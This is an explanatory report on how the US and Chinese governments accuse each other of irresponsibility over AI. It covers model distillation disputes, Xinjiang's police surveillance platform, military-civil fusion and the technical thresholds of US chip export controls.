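# How the United States and China accuse each other of irresponsibility over AI

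## What each government means by responsible AI

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI), and since the late 2010s their governments have each called the other irresponsible. In July 2026, after senior American officials threatened sanctions against Chinese companies for allegedly copying American AI models, China's Ministry of Commerce called the threats "a typical form of AI hegemonism". The English report by the state news agency Xinhua, *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), uses "AI hegemony" instead.

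Both governments want to be seen as responsible AI powers, meaning states that develop and use AI with care for others. Both also say they are interested in working together. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, according to People's Daily's *AI for good* (2026). Real cooperation on safety would mean joint or reciprocal steps to reduce AI's risks, such as shared testing methods, warnings about incidents or limits on use. Public accusations may make such steps harder to agree on, and the accusations are easy to misread because American and Chinese officials mean different things by "responsible".

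### Who speaks for each government

In the United States, the president and the White House take the lead. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, speaks on technology. The State Department presents the American position to foreign governments, the Treasury imposes sanctions, and the Commerce Department runs export controls, which require a government licence to sell listed goods or technology abroad (here mainly AI chips and the tools used to make them). The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, speaks on military AI.

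These offices sometimes make similar accusations. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Kratsios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg made similar claims of Chinese intellectual property theft. The State Department has also sent a cable accusing three Chinese companies by name, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

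Members of Congress speak separately from the administration, even when they agree with it. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of foreign entities that copy American models and authorise sanctions against them. The White House science office released its own memorandum on the subject the next day, and Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) rightly treats the two as separate steps. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* noted that the committee's support was unanimous, but a committee vote is neither law nor the president's policy. Company executives are a third group, and they have a commercial stake in the issue. Executives from OpenAI and Anthropic told the same committee that they had detected such copying, according to ASIS, a security industry association. When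 an official repeats a company's allegation, it becomes a government charge, but the repetition adds no evidence.

The Chinese government usually speaks through spokespeople for the Foreign Ministry and the Commerce Ministry, and at a higher level through Xi and Foreign Minister Wang Yi. State media articles are harder to attribute. Xinhua often only repeats a ministry's words. Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) contains both a statement by the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning and the opinions of an economist, but only Mao's statement is the government's position. The People's Daily article consists largely of interviews with academics, one of whom accuses people in the United States of "overstretching" national security, Beijing's standard phrase for treating ordinary commerce as a threat in order to restrict it. The Communist Party controls these outlets,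 so their articles are a fair guide to what it is willing to see published, but no ministry has to defend them.

### The technology in dispute

The charges repeatedly refer to compute, the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models. Compute comes from advanced chips, so American export controls concentrate on them. This is also why the Chinese Commerce Ministry accused Washington in September 2026 of pursuing a "computing power monopoly", in the words of Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The charges also refer to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

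The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can run or modify it. The Commerce Ministry calls Chinese open-weight models "open-source" in its statements. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. Officials on both sides accept that some uses of distillation are legitimate, but they disagree about which ones.

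### An argument that began in 2005

The United States and China were arguing over the word "responsible" before they argued over AI. In his 2005 speech *Whither China*, Robert Zoellick, then the American deputy secretary of state, urged China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the international system. He argued that China had prospered under that system and should now help maintain it. His specific tests were that China should explain its military spending, press North Korea to give up nuclear weapons and stop tolerating "rampant theft of intellectual property", a complaint that would still fit in a White House statement in 2026.

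Chinese interpreters struggled from the start to find a good translation of "stakeholder", as the speech's host recalls in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Robert Zoellick's Responsible Stakeholder Speech*. In the Carnegie Council's *Can "Responsible Stakeholder" Hold?* (2007), the analysts Eisenman and Stewart reported two Chinese objections to the phrase "responsible stakeholder". Some critics suspected that its praise for China's rise was a Trojan horse that would lock the country into second place. Others found it condescending, since it implied that China would be irresponsible if it declined to prop up an American-led order. Eisenman and Stewart had some sympathy with these objections, and thought that Washington's public lecturing damaged its own credibility, given American problems with health insurance and carbon emissions.

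Chinese officials and commentators kept the word "responsible" but used it for different duties. In *Defining Responsibility* (2007), published in the state magazine Beijing Review, the former ambassador Wu Jianmin put effective government at home first, because China had a fifth of the world's population, followed by duties related to the United Nations Charter, treaties, peacekeeping and development. The article criticized the West for calling a country responsible when it does what the West asks.

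The idea of a "responsible China" was in use before Zoellick took it up, although *Beijing Review* credited him with all of it. Foot, in *Chinese Power and the Idea of a Responsible State*, finds observers already describing China as a "responsible state" under Deng Xiaoping. Nordin and Smith, in *China's Rise and "Responsibility" in the 21st Century*, cite Chinese scholars who were drawing up criteria for a responsible power in 1999 and 2001. Zoellick did concentrate Chinese attention on the subject, as the scholar Weizhun Mao argues in a study of that debate.

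Nordin and Smith describe two views of what it means for China to act responsibly. On one view, China should uphold the existing international rules. On the other, it should challenge unfair rules and promote fairer ones. They point out that these views share more than their supporters admit, because both reduce responsibility to following rules and differ only over whose rules to follow. In much of the argument about AI, each government similarly accuses the other of breaking a standard that the other never accepted.

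### What Washington means

American officials have mostly used "responsible" to describe how a state treats people when it uses AI, at home and in war. They stress individual rights, human accountability and respect for law. Ethical principles guided the Pentagon's earlier "Responsible AI" policy, according to the Department of the Air Force. President Joe Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* grew out of an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI.

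The Trump administration kept the term "responsible AI" but changed much of its meaning. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, dated 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth put "Responsible AI" in quotation marks and promised "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services, so that a supplier's usage policy could not rule out a lawful military application. A new board can waive requirements that are not in statute. The strategy also states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers intend.

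In a speech that month, Hegseth redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" systems that the military employs securely and within the law, as Lopez reported for the department in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The earlier policy started from ethical principles, whereas this definition requires only truthfulness, security and legality. The law here is American law, which leaves the United States as the judge of its own conduct.

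US policy still refers to rights. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum and promised to "responsibly accelerate" military and intelligence uses of AI. The new memorandum bars national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech or conduct unlawful surveillance, requires systems that people can monitor and correct, and holds commanders accountable. It also directs agencies to help American companies protect their models against "malicious distillation attacks". This reflects a view, more prominent since 2025, that responsible states protect powerful technology from irresponsible states that steal it.

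In the same memorandum, Trump accused America's competitors of using military and intelligence AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The unclassified text names no country and gives no example, so readers can't check the accusation from the document alone.

### What Beijing means

The Chinese phrase *fuzeren de daguo*, usually translated as "responsible major country", describes what a large state owes to other states. Xi told the Boao Forum, an annual conference in China, in April 2021 that the world needed "justice, not hegemony" and that big countries should show a greater sense of responsibility. In January 2024 Wang Yi said that, as a responsible major country, China opposes hegemonism, asks for a larger say for developing countries and calls for an end to unilateral sanctions. Decoding China's *Responsible*, an entry in a dictionary of Chinese official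 language, quotes both statements.

China applies this idea to AI by arguing that every country should have access to it. Mao Ning said in June 2026 that AI "should not be owned by major countries", and called for an open and non-discriminatory environment for its development. People's Daily reports that Xi has described AI as an international public good, and cites a United Nations resolution that China proposed in 2024 on helping countries build their AI capacity. On this account, a responsible power shares the technology, respects every country's right to develop and lets every country take part in making the rules, so withholding chips is irresponsible almost by definition, whatever the security reason.

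China's own conduct is also in tension with this standard. *Decoding China* observes that China is willing to apply heavy pressure when its political and economic interests are at stake. In April 2025, its main planning agency presented "decisive countermeasures" in the trade dispute with Washington as the conduct of a responsible major power. In July 2026, according to Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026), Beijing was itself considering limits on foreign access to leading Chinese AI technology, which would be hard to reconcile with its stated support for openness.

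So a government can pass one test and fail the other. A state could share its models with every developing country while using them to watch its own citizens, or hold its agencies to strict civil liberties rules while refusing to sell chips to half the world. Officials often respond to an accusation about one test by citing their record on the other, which doesn't answer the accusation.

### Taking an accusation apart

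Martha Finnemore and Duncan Hollis argue in *Beyond Naming and Shaming* that those who accuse others of cyberattacks decide strategically how to frame the charge, while the accused deny it or decline to comment and carry on as before. Eichensehr (2020) reviews their article in *Cyberattacks, Accusations, and the Making of International Law* and insists that an accusation must also be directed at someone. Trump's remark about unnamed competitors barely meets that test, though China is the obvious candidate.

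When a charge has a clear target, it helps to ask what the accuser says happened, what standard the accused supposedly broke, what remedy the accuser wants and who the audience is. Kratsios's memorandum of 23 April 2026 is a good American example of such a charge.

Foreign entities, mostly in China, allegedly run "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American frontier models, using coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaking (tricks that get a model past its developer's restrictions), according to the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). Evidence can in principle confirm or refute this, starting with account records.

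Kratsios's standard, much like Zoellick's, is respect for property. He does not object to distillation itself. In a July post quoted by Axios, he said that legitimate distillation, which developers use to create smaller, more efficient models, plays "a vital role" in open innovation. He called distillation unacceptable when it is done secretly and on a large scale to steal proprietary technology.

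The Next Web reported that the memorandum commits the government to share intelligence with American AI companies and to explore ways of holding the perpetrators accountable. Washington can do both without Beijing's agreement. The memorandum is formally addressed to the heads of executive departments and agencies, but the White House published it three weeks before a planned summit between Trump and Xi and must have expected Chinese officials to read it.

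In its statement of 27 July, the Commerce Ministry responded to a later round of the same dispute. Its central factual claim was that American officials had threatened Chinese companies with sanctions on no factual basis. Nobody disputes the threat. Semafor reported that Bessent had said of the companies, "we have the ability to sanction them". Whether the threat had a basis depends on whether the copying took place. The ministry pointed out that Chinese and American models had come out very close together and that some Chinese models were already ahead in certain abilities. Both points are relevant to whether Chinese companies can innovate on their own, but neither shows that a particular company did not also copy. The ministry added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but it did not name any of them.

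China's standard is equal treatment. It argues that if American companies distil, punishing Chinese companies for it is a double standard, and that a state using its dominance to enforce that double standard is acting as a hegemon. The introduction to the translation by Georgetown University's CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026), notes that the ministry denies the distillation while also arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries. These defences are separate, and a government can offer both without contradiction. Evidence of copying would disprove the denial but would not answer the complaint about double standards.

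The ministry demanded that Washington correct its "hegemonic mindset", stop the threats and carry out what the two presidents had agreed, including more dialogue on AI. It also warned that China would take "all necessary measures" against any action that harmed its interests (Reuters, *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes*, 2026).

The ministry was also addressing audiences outside the American government. It appealed directly to American business by citing nearly 200 American start-ups that had asked Washington not to cut off Chinese open-source models. Its closing promise to benefit "the rest of the world" seems aimed at developing countries, which may be the most receptive to the charge of hegemony. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report from an American think tank that favours widening the American lead, concedes that some developing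 nations fear strict safety regimes would hold them back, and that Beijing has encouraged this view to America's disadvantage.

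## 2017 to 2021: Surveillance and military-civil fusion

The American case against China as an AI power took shape between 2017 and 2021, mostly under the first Trump administration. Officials' two main charges were that the Chinese government used AI to watch and repress its own people, and that it used civilian technology for its army through military-civil fusion, the national policy of moving technology, people and money between civilian and military institutions. The State Council, China's cabinet, tied AI to both practices in a plan issued on 20 July 2017, though neither had begun with AI.

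### The 2017 AI plan

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in basic AI theory by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, according to ChinAI Archive's *The Plan*. The core AI industry was to produce 150 billion yuan of output by 2020 and 400 billion by 2025. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows that the plan also recommends AI for policing and for maintaining social stability, and schedules AI laws, ethical norms and safety assessments for 2025.

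*From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) pointed out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, and that the bureaucracy was only then "lurching into motion". This was easy to miss because the plan looked like the start of a state-run effort.

The military passages worried analysts more. The 2017 article *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* noted that the plan explicitly called for military-civil fusion, so that advances in AI could quickly serve national defence. The plan's priorities included swarm intelligence, automated decision-making and autonomous unmanned systems, all with likely military uses. The article predicted friction with Washington, where politicians were already debating how strictly the government should screen Chinese investment in sensitive technology. In August 2018 Trump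 signed a defence law that strengthened investment screening, set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and gave the Commerce Department a new legal basis for export controls.

A plan is evidence of ambition, though, and a charge of irresponsibility needs evidence of conduct. The most detailed evidence came from Xinjiang.

### How the Xinjiang police platform works

Xinjiang, in north-west China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. In late 2016 the authorities began a mass detention campaign there. They held up to one million people in "political education" camps, according to estimates that the advocacy group Human Rights Watch considers credible. Police ran much of the accompanying surveillance through the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a data system from a subsidiary of CETC, a large state-owned military contractor.

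Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from a phone app that officials use to communicate with it. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018 and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineer it. The Human Rights Watch report *China's Algorithms of Repression* presents the results, which let readers trace a person's record from collection to police visit.

The platform gathers records from street cameras, some of which recognise faces, and from "wifi sniffers" that pick up the unique addresses of phones and computers. It also collects data from checkpoints and from visitor systems at housing compounds and schools. Officials enter more by hand on the street, in the camps and during home visits that residents apparently cannot refuse. The app prompts them for a person's height, blood type, political affiliation, car colour and bank account, and links everything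 to the national identity number.

The platform then flags behavior the authorities regard as abnormal. It may flag a person for using a phone registered to someone else, using too much electricity, leaving the home district without permission or staying abroad "for too long". The authorities may also investigate the relatives of someone with a new phone number. The app treats 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks, and lists 36 types of people for special attention.

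After flagging someone, the platform sends an officer an "investigative mission" with the person's details and the reason for suspicion. The officer questions the person or their family, may search the person's phone, and records on a form whether the case needs further investigation. The platform can also send warnings to checkpoints in real time. Depending on how dangerous they judge a person to be, the authorities may confine that person to their home or district, keep them out of public places, or send them to a camp or prison. The app also scores officials on how well they complete their tasks.

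A leaked spreadsheet connects these flags to actual detentions. Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the American government, received it from an anonymous source in Xinjiang in late 2018. It lists more than 2,000 detained people from Aksu prefecture, with the reason for each detention and the batch in which the platform flagged each person, according to Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020). The platform supplied names and reasons, but Human Rights Watch found that police and other officials alone decided whom to detain, with no apparent involvement by prosecutors or courts. The Taipei Times (2020) therefore slightly overstated the software's role when it reported that a computer program had "selected" these people for arrest.

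It is less clear how much of this was AI. Human Rights Watch judged that much of the platform worked by simple rules, such as calling for an investigation when a car's driver was not its registered owner. Its researchers never connected to the central servers, so they could not tell whether more advanced algorithms ran there. The system also depended on a lot of human work. From 2014, the Xinjiang authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor residents. There is strong evidence of mass surveillance and arbitrary detention, but weaker evidence that AI made them possible. Facial recognition certainly helped, but a well-staffed police state with a large database could have done much of the rest without AI.

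Beijing denies the abuse and defends the campaign as counter-terrorism. It describes the camps as vocational training centres, and in March 2019 it claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. The region had suffered real violence, including the bombing of an Urumqi market in 2014. But many or most of the behaviours that the app flags, such as avoiding the front door and not socialising with neighbours, have no clear connection with terrorism. In August 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that China had committed serious human rights violations in Xinjiang that may amount to crimes against humanity, so this part of the American charge doesn't depend on American sources.

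### The October 2019 listings

Washington acted on the charge on 9 October 2019, when the Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, a register of foreign bodies under special export controls. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang. The other eight were companies: the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the facial-recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, the speech-recognition company iFlytek, the digital forensics company Meiya Pico, and Yixin Science and Technology.

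The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) listed the organisations on human rights grounds, stating that they "have been implicated in human rights violations and abuses" during a campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance. The notice describes the police as taking part in this conduct and the companies as enabling it. It presents the conduct as contrary to American foreign policy interests and does not mention a military threat.

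The listing required a licence for every item subject to American export rules, whether a listed organisation was the buyer, an intermediary or the final user. Officials would refuse licences for most items by default, but would consider a short list of goods case by case, including some protective equipment against chemical and biological agents. The listing restricted American suppliers, but it did not freeze the listed companies' assets or ban Americans from buying their products. Human Rights Watch reported that one American supplier, Thermo Fisher Scientific, had provided Xinjiang's police with DNA sequencers.

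The notice is weak public evidence against particular companies. A committee drawn from several departments can add an organisation to the Entity List by majority vote if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against American interests or may do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security published its conclusion about the eight companies but not the facts about each one. That omission matters in the case of Megvii, because the police app contained login code from Face++, its facial-recognition service, but Human Rights Watch confirmed that the code did not work, and the company said that it had no relationship with the platform. The Commerce Department may have had other evidence, but outsiders can't assess it.

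The public case against iFlytek is stronger. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) reports that the company helped develop China's first mass system for recognising and monitoring voices and played a key role in surveillance programmes in Xinjiang and Tibet.

### Snowden and the Global Initiative on Data Security

Since 2013, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokespeople have answered American complaints about surveillance by citing PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency obtained foreigners' communications from American internet companies. They cite it as proof that the United States accuses others of what it does itself. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency, revealed PRISM that year, along with the agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records.

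The factual part of this reply is sound. The American government acknowledged the programmes, and in September 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the bulk collection of telephone records had been unlawful. But American courts, newspapers and legislators could examine the programmes, and Congress had already ended the bulk collection in 2015. Xinjiang's residents have no comparable remedy. The American programmes were also not used for mass internment. Snowden's disclosures weaken Washington's claim to be a model, but they have no bearing on whether the police in Aksu detained people for using certain apps.

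On 8 September 2020 Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi answered American accusations with a proposal, the Global Initiative on Data Security. A month earlier, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had expanded the "Clean Network", an American campaign to keep Chinese companies out of telecommunications networks, app stores and cloud services. Wang's initiative asked governments not to steal data from other states, damage their critical infrastructure or conduct mass surveillance against them. It asked companies not to install backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to take data from a product or control it. It also asked governments to judge data security on evidence, an obvious complaint about American treatment of the telecommunications company Huawei.

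Several of these commitments would be useful if both governments kept them, although the initiative was voluntary and had no means of checking compliance. Its surveillance clause objects to mass surveillance of other states, a description that fits PRISM well, but says little about a government that watches its own population. The Xinjiang platform could operate without breaching it. Beijing's standard covered responsibility between states, so it largely did not address the American charge, which was about how a state treats people.

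### Surveillance technology abroad

Exports bring the two standards closer together, because a state that sells surveillance tools to repressive governments affects people in other countries. The most systematic evidence comes from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), in which four economists assembled a database of cross-border deals in facial recognition and related surveillance technology from 2008 to 2021.

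The researchers began with 1,300 references used in a report by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and confirmed 313 deals. They then searched for deals by every company in that report and another 2,878 surveillance companies listed in a financial database. Software sorted the material and research assistants checked the entries. They found 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

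Those totals are close, so the case against China depends on what it sells and to whom. Because China exports a lot of everything, the economists compared surveillance AI with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics. Among the hundred largest economies, China was more likely than other exporters to trade with a given country, and this advantage was about 47 percentage points greater for surveillance AI than for the other technologies. After the same kind of comparison, China was also about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies, while the difference for the United States was indistinguishable from zero.

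Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. The economists found no such pattern in purchases from the United States or purchases by mature democracies. The link to unrest is less secure than their other findings. In the simplest version of the test, a large rise in unrest (one standard deviation) went with a seven-percentage-point rise in the likelihood of a purchase, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result barely meets that threshold once the economists allow for each country's trend over time. Their measure of unrest comes from automated counts of news events and includes demands and expressions of disapproval as well as riots.

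Beraja and colleagues also found that elections and related institutions deteriorated more in autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. They suggest that both the purchases and the decline may result from a government's decision to tighten control, and do not claim that the technology caused the decline. They found a similar decline, though estimated less precisely, where such governments had bought from the United States. That result deserves more attention than it gets, because it means that American companies' products have also gone to governments that were weakening their elections.

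The data have other limits. They come largely from announcements and news reports, include sales to private companies, and give a contract value for only about 5 percent of deals. They show who bought the equipment but seldom what the buyer did with it. American companies may be less likely to announce sales to autocrats, although the main comparisons hold when the economists leave the United States out. The average autocracy or weak democracy in the sample signed 8.5 deals, of which 2.2 were with Chinese exporters and 0.8 with American ones, so most were with exporters from other countries.

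Washington is right that Chinese surveillance AI goes disproportionately to undemocratic governments. There is less evidence for the stronger claim that Beijing deliberately exports its political system. The economists could not test whether the Chinese state subsidises these sales for foreign policy reasons, and they found that countries receiving more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy. Demand may explain much of the pattern, since governments that want to control protest may choose companies that developed their products for the Chinese government, which has the same aim.

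### How military-civil fusion works

Chinese leaders have tried to connect the civilian and military economies since Deng Xiaoping's reforms of 1978. Deng wanted defence factories to help the civilian economy. Xi Jinping's greater ambition is for civilian companies and universities to help modernise the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. His government made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015 and in January 2017 set up a Central Commission to direct it, according to The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*.

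Local governments put much of military-civil fusion into practice. CSET's *Tianjin Municipal Action Plan for Military-Civil Fusion Special Projects in Intelligent Technology* shows that Tianjin, a port city near Beijing, wrote a plan for fusion in "intelligent technologies" partly to carry out the 2017 national AI plan. Cities and provinces build industrial parks, universities open defence laboratories, and the PLA has published more of its tenders since 2015 so that outside companies can bid.

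Investors and officials created more than 35 investment funds for military-civil fusion after 2015, with anticipated funding of over $68.5 billion, according to *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a CNAS report by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai. That figure overstates the funds' strength. Kania and Laskai found evidence that some funds did not spend all they raised, or claimed more than they had raised, and thought that some might be returning money to the state-owned defence industry.

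Companies that want military work also face obstacles. Some weapons work requires a special certificate, which only about 1,000 private enterprises held in 2016. Foreign investment can also disqualify a company from the necessary licences, which is a problem for large technology companies with shareholders abroad. *China's Military-Civil Fusion and Military Procurement* (2021) says the policy's record may be evidence of how hard China finds it to bring market forces into its state-owned sector.

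### What American officials claimed

Pompeo's State Department described a much more complete and predatory system. Its fact sheet *What is Military-Civil Fusion (MCF)?* accused the Communist Party of removing the barriers between civilian research and the military, and of acquiring foreign technology, "including through theft", to achieve military dominance. In January 2020 Pompeo told a Silicon Valley audience that Chinese companies and researchers must share technology with the military "under penalty of law". Vice President Mike Pence made a similar claim and extended it to foreign companies in China. If Pompeo and Pence were right, any Chinese company, and any American company working with one, would be a military risk.

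Kania and Laskai found no military-civil fusion law. A 2017 amendment that some Americans cited was to the Communist Party's constitution, which binds only party members, and it merely listed fusion among the party's strategies. The national legislature had been considering a law to promote fusion since 2012 but had not passed one. China's security laws do impose broad duties to assist the state, and the authorities can pressure companies even without a law. But CNAS reports that they have mostly relied on incentives, and that companies sometimes resist. For example, when regulators demanded user data from the ride-hailing company Didi, it eventually handed over paper printouts.

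Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that about 2 percent of China's private high-tech companies did defence work, mainly in supporting roles, up from less than 1 percent in 2010. Kania and Laskai concluded that military-civil fusion was still largely an aspiration, and that Xi's intense attention to it reflected frustration with slow progress.

The exaggeration affected American policy. In May 2020 Trump ordered officials to refuse visas to some Chinese students and researchers with links to institutions that support fusion. The order defined fusion as acquiring and diverting foreign technology, which CNAS says has little to do with fusion's main purpose. The administration also cited fusion when it tried to ban the video app TikTok, though it "could produce scant evidence of national security harm", according to a commentary that CNAS (2021) published alongside the report. The commentary still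 calls the underlying concern legitimate, because Chinese companies have several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the army.

In 2023 testimony to a congressional commission, *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania still called the policy a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to catch up with and surpass the United States. The policy can strengthen China's military even if it is incomplete.

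### Who sells AI to the Chinese military

Procurement records are better evidence than official speeches from either side. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown's CSET published a study of 343 AI-related contracts, drawn from more than 66,000 PLA and defence-industry records issued in 2020. AI accounted for about 1.9 percent of the PLA's public contracts between April and November 2020. Most of the 273 suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, and only 8 percent appeared on American export control or sanctions lists.

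McFaul and colleagues, also at CSET, repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 2025. They collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024, and identified 1,560 winning organisations. Of the 338 that had won at least two contracts, close to three-quarters were "nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership.

| Type of supplier | Contracts won | Total published value | Average value |
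|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | not given here | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

State-owned companies thus still won the most money, and CETC, whose subsidiary supplied the Xinjiang platform, won more contracts than any other state-owned group. The leading nontraditional vendor was iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek until it was sold in 2021, and iFlytek executives remained among its ultimate owners. Both American charges therefore involve the same companies, or companies linked to them, which somewhat supports the view that China's surveillance and military industries overlap.

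These figures cover only part of the market. The notices exclude classified purchases, about a quarter of them give no value, and a company that reports no state ownership may still have hidden ties to the state. McFaul and colleagues also say it is unclear whether fusion policy caused the growth in new suppliers. Beijing now uses the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public, though its aims appear unchanged.

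The newer evidence somewhat strengthens Washington's argument. By 2024 private companies were doing a substantial share of the PLA's published AI work, which would have been harder to say with confidence in 2017. The evidence still doesn't support the claim that every Chinese company is a military risk. Only 3,789 organisations appeared as bidders in two years of notices, a small part of the Chinese technology sector, and most of the suppliers that CSET examined were small or specialised. American policy has nevertheless continued to widen in scope. The Biden administration later justified chip controls partly by military-civil fusion, and in June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of Chinese military companies, according to Asia Times.

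### The Pentagon's own use of commercial AI

Beijing's main reply to the fusion charge is that the United States does the same thing. Chinese scholars also use the term "military-civil fusion" for the American system, and CNAS reports that Chinese leaders and experts think the United States has the highest level of fusion of any country. China has copied parts of the American system, including the Pentagon's outreach office for technology companies and the prize competitions run by its research agency, DARPA. Amazon and Microsoft competed for a Pentagon cloud contract while Pompeo was warning Silicon Valley about China. Kania and Laskai accept that American officials who condemn fusion while ignoring these parallels invite accusations of hypocrisy.

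The United States and China both buy commercial AI for their militaries, so if that alone makes one of them irresponsible, it makes both irresponsible. The better American argument is that American companies are freer to refuse. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after its employees protested in 2018, and it continued to seek other Pentagon work. A Chinese company may delay or comply half-heartedly, but it has much less chance of winning in court or taking its complaint to the press. Hegseth's "any lawful use" order of January 2026 narrows that difference, although a supplier can still turn down the contract.

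## 2022 to early 2025: Chip controls and the charge of hegemony

The American listings of October 2019 restricted sales to named Chinese organisations. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to everyone in China. Beijing responded mainly by accusing Washington of technological hegemony, its term for using American dominance in technology to hold other countries back. American officials said the controls were about security, but three weeks before the rule, the president's national security adviser had called for the largest possible technological lead.

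### The October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence to send China any chip above a set level of performance, any computer containing such a chip, and related software and technology. Officials would refuse most applications by default.

The rule also applied to many chips made outside the United States. Under a "foreign direct product rule", a factory abroad needs an American licence if it uses certain American technology or software to make the controlled chips, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. The US government could therefore stop a Taiwanese company from making advanced AI chips for a Chinese customer.

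Another part of the rule aimed to prevent China from making such chips itself. It restricted exports of chip-making equipment to China and required American citizens and companies to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production there, even if they could not tell what the chips were for. The bureau justified this by saying that military-civil fusion made it harder to know which products would end up in weapons programmes. The Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the world's chip-making equipment, adopted their own restrictions in 2023 after American lobbying.

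### How to calculate a chip's performance

An AI chip works faster on short numbers than on long ones, so the bureau scored chips by multiplying their speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The 2022 rule covered chips that scored 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The speed of these connections matters because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips.

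A revised rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), named this score "total processing performance" and defined it as follows:

Total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a 2 because it counts this as two operations. The speeds on manufacturers' data sheets usually include this doubling, so one can usually multiply the advertised speed by the bit length. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest score counts. Exporters must use the speed for "dense" calculations, not the higher speed that some chips reach by skipping zeros.

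Nvidia's data sheet for the A100, its leading AI chip at the start of the 2020s, lists 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying by the bit length gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold, and the 8-bit figure of 624 trillion gives the same result. The A100's connection speed is exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the bureau almost certainly chose both thresholds with this chip in mind.

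Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a legal chip, the A800, with the A100's processing power but a connection speed of only 400 gigabytes per second. It later sold a slower-connecting version of the more powerful H100 as the H800.

The bureau closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection speed from the test, as the National Law Review (2023) explained. Any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed a licence. The bureau also introduced "performance density", total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Chips scoring 1,600 or more needed a licence if their density was at least 5.92. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the density test was meant to stop buyers from getting around the limit by combining many smaller chips.

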